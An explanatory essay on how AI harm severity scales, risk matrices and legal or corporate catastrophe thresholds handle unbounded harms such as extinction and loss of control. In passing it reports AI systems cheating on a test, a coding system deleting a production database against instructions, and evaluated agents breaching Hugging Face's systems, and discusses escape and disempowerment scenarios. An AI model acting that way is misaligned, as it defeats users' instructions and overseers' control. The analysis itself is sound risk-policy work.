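# Bounded severity scales and the problem of unbounded AI harms

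## What severity, heavy tails and unbounded harm mean

A severity scale is a set of ordered levels, or a numerical score, for how bad a harm is. Engineers, insurers and public authorities have long used such scales to compare very different dangers, and AI developers and regulators now apply them to the harms that advanced AI systems might cause. Most of these scales give the same grade to every event above a certain number of deaths or dollars lost. This works tolerably well for industrial accidents but less well for AI, because the possible harms include loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and experts disagree about how bad that could get.

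### Risk and the parts of a scale

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has nearly the same one.

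Likelihood estimates come from historical records, models or expert judgement. Severity scales usually measure deaths, injuries and economic damage, though some list events instead, such as a successful cyberattack or the acquisition of a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues also distinguish scales by format. A quantitative scale uses plain numbers, a semi-quantitative one uses ranges (such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths), and a qualitative one uses words like "severe".

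An invented scale might have four levels: fewer than 10 deaths, 10 to 999, 1,000 to 99,999, and 100,000 or more. The last level is the top category. It has no upper limit, so it includes both an earthquake that kills 200,000 people and the death of everyone alive. A ceiling is the largest harm or score that a scale or model allows. On this scale it is a score of 4, and in a numerical model it might be a maximum loss in dollars.

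The floor is the smallest harm that a framework or law counts as severe or catastrophic. A law that applied only to events with at least 50 deaths would have a floor of 50 deaths and might have no ceiling. Readers of AI policy documents can easily confuse the floor with the ceiling, because the documents often use "catastrophic", which sounds like the top of a scale, to mark the floor.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

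For practical purposes, a harm is unbounded if nobody can confidently set an upper limit on it, but people use the word in at least three different situations.

Sometimes the quantity has no physical limit. Clear examples are rare, and most come from mathematics. An economic model may have the loss of welfare grow to infinity as consumption falls to zero. The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, a disputed result about climate catastrophe, relies on this feature. A harm that recurred every year would also have no limit in total if the future had no end.

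More often a limit exists but lies far beyond anything on record. Deaths are the standard example, since no event can kill more people than are alive, roughly 8 billion. The Second World War, among the deadliest events in history, killed perhaps 80 million, or about one per cent of that number. Past disasters offer almost no guidance about events up to a hundred times deadlier.

Sometimes there is no agreed unit. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed published scenarios of AI loss of control on a scale of economic damage. They searched the literature for a numerical definition of "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and could not find one. They set the top of their scale at $550 trillion and described the boundary they drew for existential catastrophe as illustrative. Such a ceiling is a convention,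 and other researchers could reasonably pick a different one.

Human extinction fits two of these descriptions, depending on what one counts. The deaths of people now alive have a remote limit, which extinction would reach. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to also count the lives that would otherwise have followed, and those who do count them reach totals that depend on how long they assume humanity would have lasted.

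Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real say over their collective future, is a clearer example of a harm with no unit to measure it. It might involve no deaths, so a scale based on fatalities would score it as zero. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature". The omission is understandable because their method needed a dollar figure for every scenario, but it leaves one of the outcomes people worry about most off their graph.

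Lasting loss of control is also hard to rate for severity because it is a condition from which harms follow and has no fixed size of its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the scenarios vary in severity, and some experts take seriously the marginalisation or extinction of humanity while others find such outcomes implausible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, although the resulting state would be locked in indefinitely. Harm measured in deaths has a limit, though a remote one, but there is no unit for measuring the harm to a humanity that survives in a diminished state. If that state lasts indefinitely, the total harm also has no physical limit, at least in principle, because even a modest yearly harm adds up without end.

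### What counts as loss of control

Definitions differ in how much of this range the term covers. Two are particularly important. One comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

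In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), loss of control covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The definition sets no condition on how long the loss lasts or whether people can recover from it. Reversibility appears elsewhere in the chapter, in a list of characteristics that contribute to making any risk systemic. That entry covers both permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

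The other definition comes from the International AI Safety Report and has changed between editions. The 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues compared this wording with the Code's and found that the two cover quite different cases. A model that cheats on a test to get a high score arguably meets the Code's definition already, because its user cannot reliably direct it. They also cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Cases like the cheating model fall outside the 2025 Report's definition, since people regained control without difficulty. Stix and colleagues also noted that the 2025 wording did not make clear whether a recovery that was possible but enormously expensive would count.

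The 2026 edition mostly settles that question. Its chapter on loss of control describes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which now includes cases that are ruinous but recoverable. The glossary of the same edition, however, keeps the older phrase about having no clear path. The two definitions differ when, for example, a government knows exactly how to stop a rogue system, but would have to switch off the data centres on which its hospitals and banks depend. The chapter's definition includes that case, while the glossary's, read strictly, excludes it because the path is clear.

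Other bodies have since continued to define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) retains the condition that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes scenarios in which people passively cede it. The 2026 Report's chapter sets those passive cases aside and concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine oversight. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, uses a definition closer to the Code's in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It considers control lost when people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

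The panel was writing about a real incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Read literally, the panel's definition might cover those agents while the breach lasted. The 2026 Report's definition probably would not, because people stopped them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that much of the work on loss of control never explains what control is. This applies less to the 2026 Report, whose glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that enough disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without any AI system gaining it. If that is right, the range of possible harms is wider than takeover scenarios suggest.

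For someone building a severity scale, the Code and the Report differ mostly on the lower limit, and neither definition sets an upper one. The Report's condition on recovery excludes minor incidents, which gives the scale a rough lower limit. The Code's definition has no lower limit, so a matching scale would have to run from a rigged test score to human extinction.

### Expected harm and heavy tails

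A severity scale grades one event at a time. To compare whole risks, analysts often calculate expected harm by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths gives 10 expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of 8 billion deaths gives 8,000. By this measure the second risk is 800 times larger, although it will almost certainly never happen.

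Whether rare extremes dominate in this way depends on the tail of the probability distribution, the part that covers the largest values. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding a given size falls exponentially or faster as the size grows, and heavy (many economists say "fat") if it falls more slowly. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, where the probability that harm exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When the threshold x rises tenfold, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of 100 if α is 2, but only by a factor of 10 if α is 1.

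The table compares an exponential distribution with a power law that starts at a harm of 1 and has an α of 2. Both have an average harm of 2 units.

| Harm exceeds | Probability, exponential (thin) tail | Probability, power-law tail (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.7% | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The thin-tailed distribution and the power law give similar probabilities of harm exceeding 10. Harm exceeding 100 is practically impossible under the thin-tailed distribution, but likely enough under the power law that a prudent government would plan for it.

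When α is 1 or less, the average itself becomes infinite. The average of a quantity that cannot be negative equals the total area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities. For a power law that starts at 1, that gives:

mean = 1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/x^α) dx

∫₁^M (1/x^α) dx = (M^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and ln M if α = 1

As M grows, the second line approaches 1/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and grows without limit when α is 1 or less. When α = 1, for example, events ten times worse are exactly ten times rarer, so the band from 1 to 10 adds as much to the average as the band from 10 to 100 or from a million to ten million. The average therefore keeps growing as M rises to include more bands.

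The average number of deaths cannot be infinite, because the population is finite, but it can depend heavily on where the tail is cut off. Suppose α is 0.5, the smallest event kills one person, and the analyst counts every event above some ceiling M as if it were exactly M, as a top category does. The average is then 2√M − 1, which is about 62 with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths and about 179,000 with a ceiling of 8 billion. Changing only the ceiling raises the expected harm by a factor of almost 3,000.

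### With a ceiling and without one

A scale with a ceiling cannot distinguish very bad outcomes from the worst ones. On the four-level scale of deaths, an AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 200,000 people gets the same grade as a system with the same chance of killing everyone. A developer's safety work that reduced the second risk to the first would be enormously valuable, but it would not change the system's grade.

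If a severity scale has no upper limit, a single scenario can dominate the comparison of risks. Suppose an analyst estimates that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then counts as much as the certain death of 10 million people. If a colleague thinks the chance is closer to one in ten billion, the figure drops to 1 million. Nobody has evidence that could settle which probability is right, yet the ranking of every other risk could depend on it.

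## How AI severity scales are built and what their top category hides

Anyone who builds a severity scale has to decide where its top category starts, how wide the other levels are, and how much financial or institutional damage is equivalent to a death. These choices determine what a claim such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe" means. Three research teams have recently published scales for AI harms with enough numerical detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic. One scale is for an expert survey, another for assessing individual AI systems, and the third for comparing loss-of-control scenarios.

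### A five-level scale for an expert survey

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI would cause in the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The researchers divided AI risk into 24 domains, such as disinformation, loss of privacy and misalignment. Each expert rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters.

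For each domain, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Under business as usual, the experts assigned catastrophic harm an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With precautions, only five domains stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

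Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and that earlier research found such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also warn that the 18 results do not imply that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the domains overlap and the researchers never asked for the probability of at least one catastrophe. But the figures depend most on what the experts understood by "catastrophic".

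MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, has published the full scale, which has ten columns, one for each kind of harm. Three of them read roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
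| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The researchers adapted this scale from two earlier works. The AI Harm Framework (2023), which Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms, such as injury and property damage, from intangible ones, such as lost privacy. The other work is *Harm Severity Scales* (2024) by Simon Mylius, who also co-authored the survey.

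In the column for physical harm, the top category runs from one million deaths to about 8 billion, a factor of 8,000. The severe level, which runs from 100 deaths to a million, is wider in proportion, but confusing its two ends produces an error of about a million deaths, compared with about 8 billion in the top category. A 10% probability of catastrophic harm could therefore mean 100,000 expected deaths if every catastrophe is as small as the category allows, or 800 million if every catastrophe is extinction.

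An event could also reach the top category without causing any deaths. The researchers told the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a purely financial loss of $100 billion was enough. That is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Economists who put a price on reducing the risk of death often use about $10 million per life. At that rate, the category's threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

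The scale is also internally inconsistent. The substantial level starts at one death or $1 million, and the severe level at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so a death is equivalent to $1 million at both levels. At the catastrophic level, it is equivalent to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their columns may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

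The financial column also has a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, where the severe level ended. After testing the scale with six experts, the team concluded that this was too low, because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They raised the start of the catastrophic level to $100 billion but left the severe level unchanged. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose and must have rounded up or down. Readers cannot tell which from the published results, and losses from large cyberattacks could plausibly fall in this range.

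The finding about 18 domains is therefore good evidence that many specialists expect AI to do damage on a historic scale, but poor evidence about mass death and almost none about extinction. Each expert gave only one set of probabilities per domain and did not say which column they had in mind. The researchers also compared their results with those of forecasting tournaments. Tournament forecasters, whose definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the definition cannot explain the entire gap, but it probably explains much of it.

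### Six levels from Fibonacci numbers

A longer scale can separate the largest harms more finely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale with six Harm Severity Levels, as part of a method borrowed from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate the severity and likelihood of each scenario.

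The cut-offs come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start with 21 and multiply it by each of the following Fibonacci numbers in turn:

21

21 × 34 = 714

714 × 55 = 39,270

39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030

3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Each product is the upper end of one level and, after rounding, the floor of the next. The table gives the floors for deaths and dollar damage, with one of the paper's examples for each level. The last column divides the dollars by the deaths.

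| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | Bad multi-car crash | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | Plane crash | $10 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 9/11 attacks | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | Iraq War | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | Second World War | $10 million |
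| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Third World War | $800,000 |

The levels widen as they rise. The minimum number of deaths increases twentyfold from level 1 to level 2, and more than 140-fold from level 5 to level 6. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, this reflects how AI harms can cascade through society. That is a reason to use widening levels, but other widening sequences would have served as well as Fibonacci numbers. The team says it chose the starting point to get practical cut-offs.

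This top category covers a much narrower range of deaths than the one in the expert survey. It runs from 500 million deaths to everyone alive, a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 8,000 in the survey. Extinction does not appear in the table, but it would fall in level 6. If the builders had continued their formula, level 6 would end at 117 billion deaths, about 14 times the death toll of extinction.

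Even a factor of 16 hides large differences between harms. The paper's examples for level 6 include a nuclear war between major powers, an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period, and an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity. People could rebuild after the first two. The scale usefully includes disempowerment, which a count of deaths would miss, but it gives permanent disempowerment the same grade as a survivable war.

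The dollar column shows how easily the levels for different harms can become inconsistent. It follows a rate of $10 million per death at every level except two. At level 4 that rate would give $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably missing a zero. A separate unemployment column has a clearer mistake. Level 4 requires 12 million people out of work for a year or more, but level 5 requires only 15,000, so the closure of a few large factories would rate the same as the Second World War.

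The problem at Level 6 seems different. At $10 million per death, its floor would be $5,000 trillion, roughly ten times the value of everything people own. Wisakanto and colleagues set it at $400 trillion and do not explain why, but perhaps they wanted a loss that could actually occur. The world's total wealth limits how much money can be destroyed, but it does not limit the sum that people would pay to avoid death. A scale that uses both measures therefore has to stop converting deaths to dollars at a fixed rate somewhere near the top.

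The same event can receive very different grades on different scales. A loss of $100 billion falls in the top category of the expert survey. On the six-level Harm Severity Levels scale, it falls in level 4 under the printed thresholds, or in level 3 if level 4 was meant to start at $400 billion.

### Ratings that combine severity with likelihood

Assessors usually combine a severity level with a likelihood level in a risk matrix, a table that gives a rating for each pair. The matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues has nine likelihood levels and ratings from 0 to 9.

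The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the best-known objections to such tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to risks of vastly different size, a problem called range compression, and it can rank risks in the wrong order. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When severe harms are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are, a matrix can do worse than chance.

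Even a risk matrix with four cells can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is a low risk if neither value is high, and a medium risk if one of them is. Suppose also that more severe hazards are less likely, so that the two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, although its expected harm is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller expected harm than every low one.

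Both problems appear in the AI matrix. Its highest rating, 9, covers three cells. The mildest case in those cells is a 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths, or 350,000 expected deaths. The worst is certain extinction, or 8 billion deaths, about 23,000 times as many.

Reversed rankings are just as easy to find. The matrix rates a 0.9% chance of extinction (72 million expected deaths) at 8, but a 12% chance of 4 million deaths (480,000 expected deaths) at 9. The lower-rated risk has 150 times as many expected deaths. One step up in likelihood multiplies the probability by ten, while one step up in severity multiplies the deaths by 20 to more than 140. Since either step usually raises the rating by one, the matrix gives severity too little weight.

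The likelihood levels also have a gap between the second-lowest, which ends at a probability of one in 100 million, and the lowest, which begins at one in a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, equivalent to 8 expected deaths, falls in this gap.

Defenders of risk matrices reply that the realistic alternative is often no estimate at all. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate precise probabilities, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands avoid a false impression of precision. Their method also requires assessors to write down their reasoning, so readers can see the basis for each rating. Other defenders accept much of Cox's mathematics and conclude that people should design better matrices. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) takes this position and also suggests plotting risks on continuous axes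 instead of in cells.

Evan Levine, in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), recommended logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. The advantage comes from a basic property of logarithms:

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

If both axes use tenfold steps, an assessor can score each risk by adding its likelihood and severity level numbers. Risks with the same total differ in expected harm by at most a factor of 100. If two totals differ by one, the risk with the lower total can still have up to ten times the expected harm of the other. If they differ by two or more, the ranking is always right.

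This answers Cox well for most of the table, but it assumes that every level has an upper limit. In an open-ended top category, the error can be as large as the range of harms it contains. The practical defence also has limits. A developer can reasonably use a matrix to pick out the risks that deserve a closer look, and would presumably investigate anything rated 8 or 9, but cannot use it to decide which of two top-rated risks to reduce first.

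### A logarithmic score for loss of control

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went further with logarithms and did without levels for their main measure. They give each scenario a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100.

To find scenarios, they read 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome and that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios. They then discarded any whose outcome was too vague to estimate the economic loss, which left 12.

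The estimates for those 12 required bold assumptions. Stix and colleagues assigned the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic, $14.4 trillion, to a scenario in which an AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons and throws the world into chaos. For another, in which an AI system meant to protect American computer networks paralyses hospitals and ports, they imagined Hurricanes Sandy and Maria striking the entire United States, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

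Stix and colleagues count four scenarios as extinction, two of which come from arguments about permanent disempowerment by the philosopher Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, and Carlsmith calls it one salient route.

The final filter removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, some of them because they were too uncertain to estimate meaningfully. Those are the hardest cases to put an upper limit on, so the graph probably makes the possible harms look better understood than they are.

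The $550 trillion mark appears to be a rounded version of the team's estimate for extinction, $543.5 trillion, which is the average of two figures. One is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the reasoning that extinction would make all of it worthless. The other is $600 trillion, which the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner calculated in 2004 by valuing each life at $50,000. Posner's total implies 12 billion people, more than are alive today. With 8 billion people and $10 million per life, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and extinction would score 115, above the scale's intended maximum of 100.

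Stix and colleagues also divide loss of control into three degrees. Deviation causes little harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the main example. They set the boundary between the first two at $1.4 billion, based on a 2011 US government risk assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation.

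One axis of the graph is severity and the other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the damage already under way. The distinction is valuable because a brief disaster and a permanent one call for different preparations. But the scenarios had too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so the team used the same dollar figure for both axes. They argue that the two measures are nearly equivalent for these 12 cases, since blackouts, recessions and banking crises tend to cost more the longer they last.

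Every point therefore lies on the diagonal. The graph's construction guarantees that severe scenarios are also persistent, so the graph is not evidence that they are. It also cannot represent a harm that is modest each year but irreversible, and such harms are one of the main reasons to treat irreversibility separately.

### What the arithmetic of logarithms does to large harms

The denominator of the formula is about 14.74, so each tenfold increase in loss adds 100/14.74, or about 6.8 points. The table applies the formula to some of the losses that Stix and colleagues discuss.

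| Loss | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $31 | An AI agent buys a dozen eggs without asking | 10 |
| $1.4 billion | Boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control | 62 |
| $3 billion | An AI system steals money from financial institutions | 64 |
| $14.4 trillion | A pandemic as costly as COVID-19 | 89 |
| $16.7 trillion | A slump on the scale of the Great Depression | 90 |
| $543.5 trillion | Human extinction | 100 |

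The eggs and the bank theft are 54 points apart on the score, while a pandemic and the end of humanity are 11 points apart. The scale also makes mistakes hard to see. A footnote in the paper gives the smallest loss on the graph as $30 billion, but the appendix gives it as $3 billion. This tenfold difference would move the point by less than 7% of the axis.

Averaging scores is more dangerous because it can greatly understate expected harm. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to cause a loss of $1.4 billion or $550 trillion. These losses score 62 and 100, and the average score of 81 converts back to about $0.9 trillion. The true average loss is $275 trillion, roughly 300 times as much. Because the scores are logarithmic, averaging them gives the geometric mean of the two losses, which is the square root of their product. The larger loss has far less influence on this mean than on expected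 harm.

Multiplying scores by probabilities can also rank risks wrongly. A 50% chance of losing $1.4 billion would get 31 points (half of 62), and a 1% chance of losing $550 trillion would get 1 point, though the second risk is almost 8,000 times larger in expected dollars. Analysts can avoid both errors by converting scores back into dollars or deaths before averaging or weighting them. Stix and colleagues make neither error, because they use the score only to place points on a graph and do not estimate probabilities.

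Saeri and colleagues, however, do average severity levels, ranking the 24 domains of AI risk by their mean on a scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tie at 3.49, yet the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. False information has a slightly lower mean of 3.44, but its chance of catastrophe is only 12.8%. The mean hides these differences because moving ten percentage points of probability from "negligible" to "minor" raises it as much as moving ten from "severe" to "catastrophic". The study also reports each domain's probability of catastrophic harm, which is more useful to anyone concerned with extreme outcomes.

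Logarithmic scales can place a small theft and a world war on one axis, they suit estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten, and they keep most of the errors in a risk matrix small. But if the score has a fixed maximum, someone still has to choose a ceiling. If Stix and colleagues had valued extinction at $80,000 trillion and kept it at 100 points, the pandemic would have scored 78 instead of 89, even with the same estimate of its harm.

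Logarithms also do not provide a common unit for different kinds of harm. An analyst still has to decide how many dollars a death or a lost democracy is worth, and any mistake in that decision affects the score. A logarithmic scale of deaths cannot score disempowerment that causes no deaths, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

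## The minimum harms that company frameworks and laws call catastrophic

Developers and legislators mostly avoid choosing a maximum for catastrophic harm by setting only a minimum. They rarely distinguish between harms above that minimum, so the resulting severity scale has two levels, and the upper one includes everything from a bad industrial accident to human extinction.

### The figures in American law

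California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

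New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The 2026 amendments matched the definition to California's, which lowered the casualty minimum to 50 and left the damage minimum unchanged.

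Because the harm must come from a "single incident", a model could contribute to a thousand separate accidents with ten deaths each, 10,000 deaths in total, without any one accident reaching the floor. Economic harm counts only if it is damage to property, and a court might not count lost wages or a recession. Evading human control is one of the three routes to catastrophe, but it counts only if the required casualties or damage follow, so permanent disempowerment without deaths or destruction could fall outside the definition.

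California partly makes up for this with a lower reporting threshold. Developers must tell the state about any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is harmed.

### The figures in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safeguards deal with smaller harms.

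The second minimum, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is much lower. OpenAI wrote this framework to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and it covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the older one reflects the company's own priorities and can go beyond what the law requires. The newer document also differs slightly from California's law, which counts deaths and serious injuries together. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the law's minimum but not OpenAI's figure of 50 fatalities. The difference may have little practical effect, since OpenAI gives its figure as an example of the risks the framework covers.

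The higher floor may change. In August 2026, after its agents had breached Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it classified a new model in *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by stage of a model's life, from sandboxed research to public release.

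The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used nearly the same figures. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes catastrophe without numbers. To qualify, an outcome must have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The framework's scenarios are no more exact. One involves a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and a reader could reasonably take "significant financial loss" to mean anything from a few million dollars upwards.

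Google DeepMind has declined to give a figure for the minimum harm. A 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues at the company describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves it to society to decide which harms qualify.

### How the floors compare

The table lists the floors from lowest to highest. The EU's Code, which also has no figure, appears at the end.

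| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | No figure in the definition | No figure in the definition |
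| Google DeepMind, statement by Shah and colleagues | No figure | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's minimum is about 40 times California's legal minimum for casualties and 200 times for damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

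Both texts also set damage floors that are high compared with their casualty floors. At $10 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to 100 deaths and $200 billion to 20,000. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with a financial threshold a hundred times too low to match its threshold of a million deaths.

All these differences are small compared with the range of harms above the minimums. A category that starts at 50 deaths and extends to the death of everyone alive spans a factor of 160 million, compared with 8,000 for the top category of the expert survey.

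### How the EU's Code leaves the scale to developers

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk through its effects on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and requires that those effects could spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. The Code of Practice requires developers to set their own measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must explain how they use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If tiers do not suit a risk, they may use other criteria.

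Developers who follow the Code also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do so in words, a matrix or numbers. A company can therefore comply by rating a risk "critical" without saying how many deaths that means.

OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the highest loss-of-control tier if it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. These criteria describe the model and don't specify how much harm might follow. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also commits to considering the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept a risk, but it gives no figure for what would be acceptable.

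The Code does grade severity in one place, its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report deaths, regardless of how many people die.

### Levels above the floor

Companies do distinguish between models that could cause severe harm, though mainly by capability. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For biology, the distinction partly follows severity, because OpenAI warns that a novel agent of the Critical kind could cause millions of deaths. For cyberattacks, it mentions "catastrophe" at the Critical level but gives no number. If a model reaches the Critical level in either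 area, OpenAI is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

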